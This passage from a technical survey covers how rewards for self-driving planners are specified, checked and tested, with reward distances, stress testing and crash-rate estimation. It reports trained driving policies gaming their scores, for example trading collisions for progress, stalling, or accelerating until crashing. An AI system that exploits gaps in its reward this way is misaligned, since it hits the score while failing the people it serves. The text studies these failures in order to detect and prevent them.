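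NoRD improved under both conditions. It chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have limited what the training could exploit. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may also have improved because it started from a lower score and had more genuine faults to correct.

### Behaviour the score does not cover

PDMS gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in speed and in all the scored properties, but one trajectory in each pair went the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average PDMS of the two groups differed by 0.00002. As training raised ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905, its score for driving in the right direction fell only slightly, from 0.980 to 0.967. NoRD's direction score rose, so omitting a term from the reward permits bad behaviour but does not always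 produce it.

Rewarding speed can also cause problems. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a hand-written reward with a large speed term. The policy learned only to accelerate and soon crashed. With a smaller speed reward, the cars learned to avoid crashes by changing lanes, but they kept switching back and forth, so the researchers added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

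*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports the opposite fault. An engineer can steer its simulated road users towards a high score for speed, acceleration, safety or keeping to the road. The speed score penalises fast movement and was meant to produce calmer drivers. In an early version, 76% of the steered road users stalled, but the measured response to the speed setting was six times as large as in the final version, so the early version was better by the score alone. Lu, Zhu and Wang caught the fault by also checking how many vehicles had stopped and how vehicle speeds compared with the recordings. Koev's junction policy, trained on a recovered reward, likewise avoided collisions mainly by standing still.

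Rewards based on human ratings can also leave gaps. For one public benchmark, people rated several possible trajectories in each scene, and a formula scores a new trajectory by how close it comes to the highly rated ones. The formula checks the position only at three and five seconds. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy could swerve between those two times without lowering its score. To prevent this, they trained on a version that checks every second from one to five, so they did not measure how often a policy would have exploited the gap.

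Their experiments do show that too much training can make a policy worse, even by the original measure. When they sampled plans for several different manoeuvres in each scene, the rating on scenes kept out of training rose from 7.68 to 8.21. When they sampled plans for only one manoeuvre, the rating reached a lower peak and had declined by the end of training.

### Reward models fitted to scores

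Computing a benchmark score for every plan during training is slow and requires detailed labels, so some researchers train a network to predict the score. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to reproduce eight sub-scores that the NAVSIM simulator had computed for a wide range of trajectories. They describe the model as a product of inverse reinforcement learning, but no step infers what reward would explain how people drive, so the results are not evidence about rewards recovered from human driving.

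After reinforcement learning, the planner's extended PDMS rose from 74.4 to 74.9 out of 100, even though the policy had become less safe. The policy drove faster, which raised its progress score from 83.9 to 96.2, but its no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9, nearly doubling the shortfall from a perfect score.

Jiang and colleagues' reward may have encouraged this because it is a weighted sum of the predicted sub-scores, whereas the benchmark multiplies by the no-collision term. With a sum, progress can make up for a collision that is sure to happen, which is impossible with a product.

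The gain also depended on the weight given to an imitation term in the training, which kept the policy close to human driving. Of the three weights tried, 0.5 gave the total of 74.9. Weights of 1.0 and 0.1 gave 73.9 and 73.4, both lower than before reinforcement learning. The weight of 0.1 produced the most progress but the lowest total.

Jiang and colleagues used NAVSIM for both the training scores and the test, and they report no separate closed-loop trial. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that scores on open-loop benchmarks such as NAVSIM only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, and a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%.

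Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test in *DriveReward*. They trained a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, as the reward model. The training data were PDMS values and two other labels: whether a plan follows the navigation command, and whether a larger AI model classified it as legal. They then used the reward model to train a planner, which they tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark with a different simulator and its own driving score.

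| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS computed by formula | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Formula plus the two further labels | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The improvement in driving score is stronger evidence of better driving than a higher PDMS would have been, because training never used the driving score. Training on the learned reward produced about three quarters of the gain that came from training on the formula it imitates. But comfort fell sharply, and it fell most with the reward that gave the best driving score. PDMS has a comfort term, but nearly every plan passes it, so it gives the training algorithm almost no signal to preserve comfort. Zhu and colleagues found that only 0.14% of their NAVSIM evaluations failed the term.

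Chen and colleagues also used the model to score four plans from an existing planner and pick the best. Perfect choices would have raised the PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, and the model's choices raised it to 90.5. Progress improved from 84.4 to 87.1, but the no-collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0. Choosing among four existing plans gives little opportunity for reward hacking, so ordinary mistakes more likely explain the fall. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, the model misjudged whether a plan was free of collisions about one time in five.

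## Checking a reward and recognising unfamiliar situations

Engineers can find some faults in a reward with pencil and paper before they train a policy on it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Engineers wrote these rewards by hand, so the results don't show how often rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning fail, but most of the checks work on any reward.

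### Does a crash score higher than staying parked?

The simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues calculated the scores for the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 0.00002 points for collision damage and 2 points for moving fully into the wrong lane. The table assumes a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h.

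| Drive | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

The researchers could estimate these totals for nine published rewards. Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked.

The other two rewards passed this check but still tolerate frequent crashes. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues looked for the mix of successful and crashing drives that scores the same as not driving. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing halfway and −1 for standing still until time runs out. If p is the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point is

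0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

so p is 0.835, or about five successes per crash. The crossing is only about 20 metres long, so a policy that crashes every 0.11 kilometres scores as well as one that never moves. The stricter reward breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. By the researchers' estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

The break-even point can also depend on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. Standing still at the intersection loses 1 point because the limit is 20 seconds. For intersections with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, which raises the loss to 3 points. If the other two scores stayed the same, the reward would break even at one crash per 0.05 kilometres, so a car could crash more often where it can see less and still score higher than by standing still.

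The crash penalty in the CARLA reward would have to be about 500 million points for one crash to cancel the reward from 500,000 kilometres of driving. With a penalty that large, a policy that is still learning might learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty to its full value during training.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which gives a basis for choosing the penalty. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. At that value, an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death costs 1.2 cents. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving two seconds is worth 1.1 cents, so a manoeuvre that adds that risk to save two seconds is not quite worthwhile.

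### Which checks work on a recovered reward

Several of the other checks require more judgement. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits as well as outcomes, without showing that this was safe. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined ten rewards in detail, and all ten left out at least one outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort or obeying the law. They also advise looking for loopholes and for outcomes that a reward counts twice. An engineer can test for a loophole by editing only the bad behaviour out of an example drive and checking whether the score falls.

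Another warning sign is tuning the reward until the trained policy looks right. All eight research groups that described their process had done this. The resulting reward may suit only one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues consider the check for such tuning the only one that doesn't carry over directly to learned rewards.

Comparing a crash with driving on can be misleading when the reward is recovered from recordings. Maximum-entropy fitting uses differences in score between candidate trajectories. If the candidates all last five seconds, adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the recordings can't determine that constant. But as in adversarial training, the constant can decide whether a crash that ends the trajectory early scores higher than driving on. A fairer check compares two candidates of equal length, one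 that hits the car in front and one that stops behind it.

In the braking example, this kind of question immediately exposes the flaw in reward B, a reward that dry-road recordings could not rule out. But the check misses any fault that nobody thinks to ask about.

### A driving test for rewards

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) try to find the smallest set of questions needed to check a car's reward. They assume that the car maximises a weighted sum of features and that the tester knows what those features are. The tester asks the car which of two trajectories it ranks higher. Suppose the features are seconds of delay and near misses, and the tester would accept a delay of 20 seconds to avoid a near miss, but not one of 200 seconds. Two questions check both limits. The method would remove a third question about a 10-second delay, because any car that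 accepts 20 seconds also accepts 10.

In a driving simulator, the best tests classified every reward correctly when the preferences came from a synthetic person whose reward the researchers knew. One of these tests needed six questions, chosen from 100 preferences. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Real people may answer inconsistently or care about something that is not on the feature list.

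If the features leave out traffic approaching from behind, no question in the test can reveal the omission. The test also assumes that the car behaves optimally under its reward, so it could pass a car that has the right reward but whose trained policy has learned to drive badly in some situations. A test that asks only for the car's actions avoids that assumption, but Brown and colleagues show that it can't prove exact alignment, because a policy that sometimes acts at random might choose differently the next time.

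### Distances between rewards

Researchers can also compare two rewards directly, using reward distances designed to ignore scaling and shaping. These changes can alter every number in a reward without changing the best behaviour, so a plain numerical difference is misleading.

Comparing rewards directly can reveal errors that don't show up in a trained policy's behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a reward which gets only the best option right looks correct until that option becomes unavailable.

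Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes three steps:

1. Remove any shaping, by adjusting each transition's reward for the average rewards available from its start and end states.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping are at distance 0. Uncorrelated rewards are at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

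Even on roads with different dynamics, regret is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance times the size of the true reward. K measures how much more common any given transition is on the car's drives than in the comparison data. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a reward size equal to the largest possible reward, this limit is informative only if the distance is below 0.125. If some transition is 100 times as common on the car's drives as in the comparison data, the distance has to be below 0.00125.

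The first step causes a problem in practice because it averages over jumps between arbitrary states, including impossible ones, such as a car going from 40 metres behind another to 5 metres ahead of it in a tenth of a second. A learned reward has no training data for such jumps, so it can return almost any number for them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A policy trained on one learned reward scored 12.0, better than the 9.6 from training on the true reward. Yet the EPIC distance between that learned reward and the true one was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward.

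The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), an alternative to EPIC, uses a transition model to compare rewards on movements that are close to possible. Under DARD, the same reward was 0.03 from the true reward. In a robot-arm task, one learned reward led to a score of 82 and another to 33. EPIC wrongly placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better one, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

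DARD is unreliable when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, which could be a problem for driving. In a tenth of a second, braking at 5 metres per second squared instead of holding speed changes the gap by only 2.5 centimetres. A smooth penalty on short gaps hardly changes over that distance, so noise in the learned reward could outweigh the real difference. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that a transition model trained on ordinary traffic may never predict a collision. If the comparison data contain no collisions either, two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions can look identical.

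*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced distances that also ignore redistribution, which shifts reward between possible outcomes of one action. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment, and a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret there. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

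The guarantee applies only to that one environment. In the braking example, reward A gives +1 for stopping in time and −9 for a near miss, and reward C reverses the signs. Their STARC distance is zero on a dry road, where both give late braking an average reward of zero. In the rain the distance is at its maximum, because A ranks slowing early above late braking and C does the opposite. An engineer who uses STARC therefore needs the transition model of the road where the car will drive. If EPIC weights slowing early, stopping in time and a near miss equally, its distance between A and C is almost 1 in any weather.

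Sampling errors are another obstacle. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. Such estimates can rank rewards by similarity, but a company could not safely approve a reward just because its estimated distance fell below some threshold.

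### What to compare a driving reward with

Calculating a distance requires two rewards, and nobody has the true reward for real drivers, but a company could build a substitute. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that experts score a small set of recordings by hand, so that engineers can fit a reference reward to those scores and compare rewards from different IRL algorithms with it. If the EPIC distance between the reference and the true reward is ε, a recovered reward at distance d from the reference is at most d + ε from the true one. However, ε is unknown unless someone can also obtain values of the true reward.

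They also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the true reward. Whenever a company retrains its reward on new recordings, it can measure how much the new version differs from one that has worked well. This would reveal an unexpected change, but not a fault that both versions share.

### Keeping several possible rewards

Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It multiplies each reward's prior, its probability before the recordings are considered, by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, which is usually calculated by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Because there are too many rewards to list, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a change to the weights, computes the best behaviour under the new weights and randomly accepts or rejects the change, with a higher chance of acceptance if the new weights fit the recordings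 better. Over many rounds, it visits rewards in proportion to their probability.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses these samples to estimate how bad a policy could be. For each sampled reward, the method computes how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. It then sorts the shortfalls and takes a value near the top as the bound. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest shortfall is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile. In a grid task and a simulated driving task, this bound was tighter and more accurate than one that assumed the worst possible feature weights.

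In the braking example, the result depends heavily on the prior. If rewards A, B and C are equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after the dry-road recordings. The 95th-percentile shortfalls in the rain then equal the worst-case losses from the earlier discussion, 3.5 for slowing early and 2.5 for braking late. Both are large, which is a useful sign that the recordings don't determine how to drive in the rain. But braking late, the more dangerous policy, has the smaller shortfall unless the prior excludes C.

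*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of bound to decide what to ask a demonstrator next. In this example, a demonstration on a wet road would be a sensible request.

A low bound still assumes that the behavioural model is correct. If most drivers brake later than they would like, more recordings raise the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward and lower the bound.

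Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to rewards that engineers write. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the situations they had in mind, but not necessarily in others. According to Knox and colleagues, engineers can use the method to look for one reward that explains several hand-written ones. Suppose an engineer wrote reward B after testing only on dry roads. Rewards A and C would have produced the same dry-road driving, so all three remain plausible. A cautious planner could choose the action with the best worst-case score. In the rain, slowing early scores −0.5 under all three rewards, while late braking scores −3, 0 or 3 depending on the reward, so the planner slows early.

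This rule gives the right answer even with C on the list, unlike the rule that minimises the largest shortfall. It needs scores with a common zero point, which the fixed −0.5 provides here. If every candidate reward lacks a feature for near misses, nothing in them makes the planner cautious.

### Noticing an unfamiliar scene on the road

Once the car is driving, its software has to recognise situations its training did not cover. A common approach is to train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. The models tend to agree on familiar scenes, where the data constrain them all, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

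Filos, Tigas and colleagues built a planner on this idea in 2020, called robust imitative planning. Each of its models estimates how likely a human would be to drive a given trajectory. The logarithm of that probability works much like a recovered reward, since under the maximum-entropy formula it equals the trajectory's reward minus a constant that all the candidates share. In this invented example, three models score two candidates:

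| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 |
| Follow | −3 | −4 | −3 | −3.3 | −4 |

A planner that averages the models' scores chooses to pass, while one that uses the worst score chooses to follow, because one model assigns a very low probability to a human passing. A wide spread in the scores for passing can also trigger a warning, after which a variant of the method prompts a human driver for a decision.

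The researchers tested the planner on CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks with features such as roundabouts and hills that were missing from the training data. The planner could detect and recover from some of these shifts, but not all. Judging each candidate by its worst score across the models can help even without an explicit warning, but only if at least one model gives the dangerous candidate a low score.

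An engineer cannot judge from the detection rate alone whether a warning is usable. Suppose one ten-second scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. It also gives about four warnings per hour, far too many for the car to stop on a motorway each time. Slightly increasing the following distance after each warning might be acceptable, but it would not help with an obstacle that the car has misinterpreted.

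The warning also has to come early enough for the car to stop. At 25 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop. If the warning comes 40 metres before a stationary obstacle, the car still hits it at 15 metres per second.

Some methods assign unfamiliar objects to existing categories instead of warning about them. GIFT, the tabletop-robot method from Amin and colleagues, either matches a new object to a counterpart from training or classes it as a distractor, with no third category for doubtful cases. A driving system built the same way could class a horse as a distractor and ignore it when planning, so the system would need a separate warning for doubtful matches.

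### When the scene is familiar and the reward is wrong

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the current scene with the training data, but it doesn't test whether the reward is right for that scene. Disagreement between sampled rewards can reveal some reward errors, but only if the samples include rewards that would lead to different actions.

| Situation | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Disagreement between rewards |
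|---|---|---|
| A horse on the road | Likely to warn | Warns if the rewards score the horse differently |
| A wet road after dry-road training | Warns if the sensors register the wet surface | Warns if the samples include both A and B |
| A stationary queue where recorded drivers usually braked too late | No warning | No warning if every reward assumes they braked as they wished |
| Fast traffic from behind, with no feature for it in any reward | No warning if such traffic was common in training | No warning |

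The horse may even trigger an unnecessary warning, since a correct reward for avoiding large objects could already cover it. The queue is more dangerous because the car has encountered thousands like it, and every model outputs the same late braking with high confidence.

Adding more models of the same kind does not help, because ten networks with different random starting points still use the same recordings, feature list and behavioural model. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when the true reward is unknown, a large cluster of similar learned rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result. This inference is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all assume that drivers judge speed correctly.

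Engineers could vary the assumptions, for example by fitting some rewards as if drivers underestimate their closing speed. Those rewards would favour braking earlier at the queue, so their disagreement with the others would now produce a warning. It would also produce warnings wherever drivers had judged their speed correctly, and engineers may not be able to tell from the recordings alone which warnings are correct. They could ask the drivers whether they had meant to brake that late.

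## Simulation and scenario testing before release

Simulated driving may reveal reward faults that nobody thought to check for on paper, but only if bad behaviour has roughly the same consequences in the simulator as on the road.

### What a simulator has to get right

Suppose a car's recovered reward has no feature for traffic approaching from behind. The car pulls out at 25 metres per second, 20 metres in front of a van travelling at 33. If the van brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 8 metres before their speeds match, plus 8 metres for every second the van's driver takes to react. The van stops closing with 4 metres to spare if its driver reacts after one second, but hits the car if the driver takes two.

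If every simulated driver reacts instantly, as the basic IDM formula assumes, the lane change looks safe and evaluators don't notice the missing feature. In log replay, the van doesn't brake and hits the car after 2.5 seconds, but evaluators who ignore rear-end collisions in replay, as Phan-Minh and colleagues did, would still miss the fault.

The simulator also has to model the car's motion realistically. Reward B, which favours late braking in any weather, looks harmless in a simulator with only dry roads.

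Sensor errors change the features used to calculate the reward. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 2 metres per second, the time to collision is 10 seconds. An error of 2 metres per second in the measured closing speed changes that to either 5 seconds or no collision. A simulator that supplies exact positions can't show how well the planner works with such errors, but it still helps with diagnosis because it rules out faulty sensors as the cause of a crash.

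Finally, dangerous events have to occur in the simulator, and engineers need to know how common they are on real roads.

| Simulator | How other road users move | Reward faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | They repeat a recording | Those that depend on how others react |
| Rule-based traffic | They follow a formula such as the IDM | Those that matter when drivers are slow or erratic |
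| Learned traffic | A network trained on recordings controls them | Those that matter in situations missing from the recordings |
| Generated sensor world | In any of these ways, while a generative model draws the camera images | Those triggered by things the model draws wrongly |

Rahmani and colleagues find that rule-based models reproduce overall traffic flow but not the variety of individual drivers. Learned traffic can be more varied, and in nuPlan-R it reversed the ranking of two planners. But it also has to react plausibly to actions the recorded car never took, which Rahmani and colleagues call counterfactual validity. Comparing simulated traffic with the original recordings can't establish counterfactual validity, because the recordings contain only reactions to what happened.

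### Do open-loop rankings predict closed-loop ones?

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so developers often compare planners by their open-loop scores first. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that the usual open-loop measure, distance from the human's path, had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving quality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) that the open-loop winner of the 2023 nuPlan competition did poorly in closed loop. They also cite a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a popular dataset.

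Wang and colleagues at Bosch then asked whether newer open-loop scores are more useful. They collected published results for planners tested both in open loop on NAVSIM and in closed loop on Bench2Drive, where the car drives whole routes among reacting traffic. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the planners in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
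|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM's overall score (PDMS) | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |

A shorter distance is better, so a good distance measure would have a correlation near −1. The published correlation of −0.36 is far from that, and it seems to be a mistake, since the seven pairs of scores that Wang and colleagues list give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

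The correlation of 0.90 for PDMS is much better, but it comes largely from separating weak planners from strong ones. The three planners with the lowest PDMS also rank lowest in closed loop, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6, and a company deciding what to release is usually choosing among its better planners.

One of those five, SafeDrive, had the best open-loop results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, yet came fifth of eight in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules behind these eight results report slow driving separately and don't deduct it from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more open-loop progress than the two planners that overtook it in the closed-loop ranking. The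 difference between replayed and reacting traffic may explain more of SafeDrive's drop.

*iPad* (2025) found a similar problem when comparing 20 versions of a single planner design, saved late in training. Versions with higher overall and progress scores in open loop tended to drive better in closed loop, but those with better scores for collisions and time to collision tended to drive worse. The paper suggests this was because the open-loop test used replayed traffic. An engineer who picked the version with the fewest open-loop collisions would probably have picked one that drove relatively poorly in closed loop.

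Tests of understanding also predict driving performance imperfectly. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models on three levels of open-loop task and then in closed-loop driving. Task scores correlated with driving performance at 0.664 for the basic level of relating language to what is in the scene, 0.596 for combining information about the scene, and 0.418 for higher-level reasoning.

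These correlations can also disappear once developers train on the score. Zhu and colleagues' whole-plan reward, for example, raised both the open-loop score and the number of collisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing planners on at least one benchmark based on real recordings and one closed-loop benchmark with traffic that reacts to the car. Even the closed-loop score does not measure safety alone. In Bench2Drive, a car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian still gets half its points.

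### Searching for the likeliest crash

Most randomly simulated driving is uneventful. Adaptive stress testing looks for crashes on purpose. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The planner stays fixed while a search algorithm controls its surroundings:

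1. At each step, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as how hard the car in front brakes or how large an error the sensors make.
2. Its reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely ones cost it more.
3. If the run ends without a crash, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to crashing.
4. Reinforcement learning or tree search repeats the process, looking for the highest total.

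The search returns the most probable crash it could find. Suppose a planner crashes if the car in front brakes unusually hard, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also crashes if three independent disturbances coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are −9.2 for the first crash and −13.8 for the second, so the search ranks the first crash higher.

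A search that controls the simulated traffic could expose flaws in the reward that the engineer doesn't already know about. For example, it could reveal that the reward has no feature for vehicles behind the car by having a van approach quickly just before a lane change. The search produces examples of crashes but doesn't estimate how often they would happen. If it finds none, it may have been too short.

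### Estimating a crash rate

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in simulation and then corrects the results for the change. Suppose a hard cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in one cut-in out of ten. That is one crash per 100,000 encounters, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million encounters to produce 100 crashes.

An engineer could instead put a cut-in into half the runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 2,000 runs, about 1,000 would contain a cut-in and 100 would end in a crash. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000. This method takes 5,000 times fewer runs and is about as precise.

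The general formula is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ crashᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and crashᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The traffic in run i, xᵢ, has probability p(xᵢ) in ordinary driving and q(xᵢ) in the test. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if every kind of crash that could occur in ordinary driving could also occur in the test.

The formula is hard to use for long drives because the weight p/q is a product with a factor for every manoeuvre of every vehicle. If hundreds of those factors differ from 1, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

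Feng and colleagues (2023) avoid this with dense reinforcement learning, which leaves the traffic natural most of the time. A trained agent makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely only at critical moments, so all the other factors equal 1. To train the agent, they removed the uncritical moments from its data and joined the critical ones together, because the uncritical steps would have obscured the few that affect the chance of a crash. They tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic.

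Even at the lower figure, roughly 1,600 miles would provide evidence equivalent to the 1.6 million crash-free miles that the rule of three requires. But the estimate is unbiased only for the crash rate under the traffic model p. If real drivers cut in three times as often as drivers in the model, the real crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate, however many runs the engineer adds. If drivers in the model never speed up while being overtaken, no weighting can make the estimate include the crashes this causes.

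### Crashes the tested car could have avoided

A search for crashes in simulation can find some that no reward would have prevented. Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the automated car, travelling 10 metres per second slower. Even if the automated car instantly brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it closes 7.1 metres before matching the other car's speed. If it has no room to swerve, it crashes however good its reward is, so engineers can't judge the reward from the crash alone. The impact speed might still help them judge it, since a sensible reward favours braking even when a collision is certain.

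Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore look for crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. Their method, CARS, has three parts:

1. A classifier rates how threatening each nearby vehicle is, ten times a second. The highest-rated vehicle becomes the attacker, and another takes over only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row.
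2. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic generates the attacker's movements. Reinforcement learning then trains it to approach and hit the tested car.
3. After a crash, the simulator repeats the attacker's movements with a model of a careful driver in place of the tested planner. The crash is attributable to the planner only if the careful driver avoids it.

CARS was compared with three other generators on city driving from the nuScenes dataset. The same trained attacker was then used against other planners and in other traffic.

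| Generator and setting | Attributable crashes | Attacker's time steps with physically implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| CARS, simpler version of the planner | 87.8% | 0.04% |
| CARS, planner of a different design | 86.0% | 0.02% |
| CARS, Chinese motorway | 76.4% | 0.00% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 2.32% |

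More than nine in ten of the crashes found with STRIVE would have been of little use for evaluating the planner. CARS transferred well to other planners without retraining, but less well to roundabouts. Part of that drop may come from the careful driver, which can only brake along a fixed path, so the method counts a crash as unavoidable even when a person would have swerved to safety. CARS also uses only one attacker at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

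The percentages describe the crashes the generator produced, so they are not crash rates for any planner. An attributable crash also doesn't prove the reward is at fault, because the planner may have mispredicted the other car or had no safe candidate to choose from.

To check whether the reward is at fault, an engineer could use it to score both the careful driver's escape and the crash, with the attacker's true movements in each. The reward is wrong if the crash scores higher, but if the escape does, the fault is more likely in the prediction, the candidate trajectories or the policy. Xiao and colleagues did not try this, and the planners they tested were diffusion models. Engineers can also use the scenarios as training data, but a planner trained on them must be tested on new ones.

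### Who counts as a careful driver?

Whether a crash counts as the planner's fault or as unavoidable depends on the reference driver. Suppose the slower car cuts in 20 metres ahead instead of 5. A driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds needs 14.6 metres to avoid a crash, while one who reacts after 1.5 seconds needs 22.1 metres and can't avoid it. A planner that crashes here is therefore at fault only if it is judged against the driver who reacts sooner.

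Xiao and colleagues checked their nuScenes crashes against three reference models, all linked to existing regulation or published safety rules. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which model is used.

In June 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, introduced a reference driver model called ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. Its earlier model, NIEON, mainly predicts when an unimpaired driver watching the danger would react. ReD also predicts what the driver does next, including braking, swerving or both. The modelled driver updates their beliefs about other road users as events unfold and can slow down early to avoid danger. Waymo uses ReD to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. Because ReD needs no human annotation, Waymo says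 it could be applied to thousands of scenarios.

ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The theory models the outcomes a person prefers as outcomes they expect, so these expectations function much like a reward. ReD can therefore be misspecified in the same ways as a recovered reward. If its reactions are too slow, the car is excused for crashes that a careful person would have avoided, and if they are too fast, the car is blamed for crashes that nobody could have avoided.

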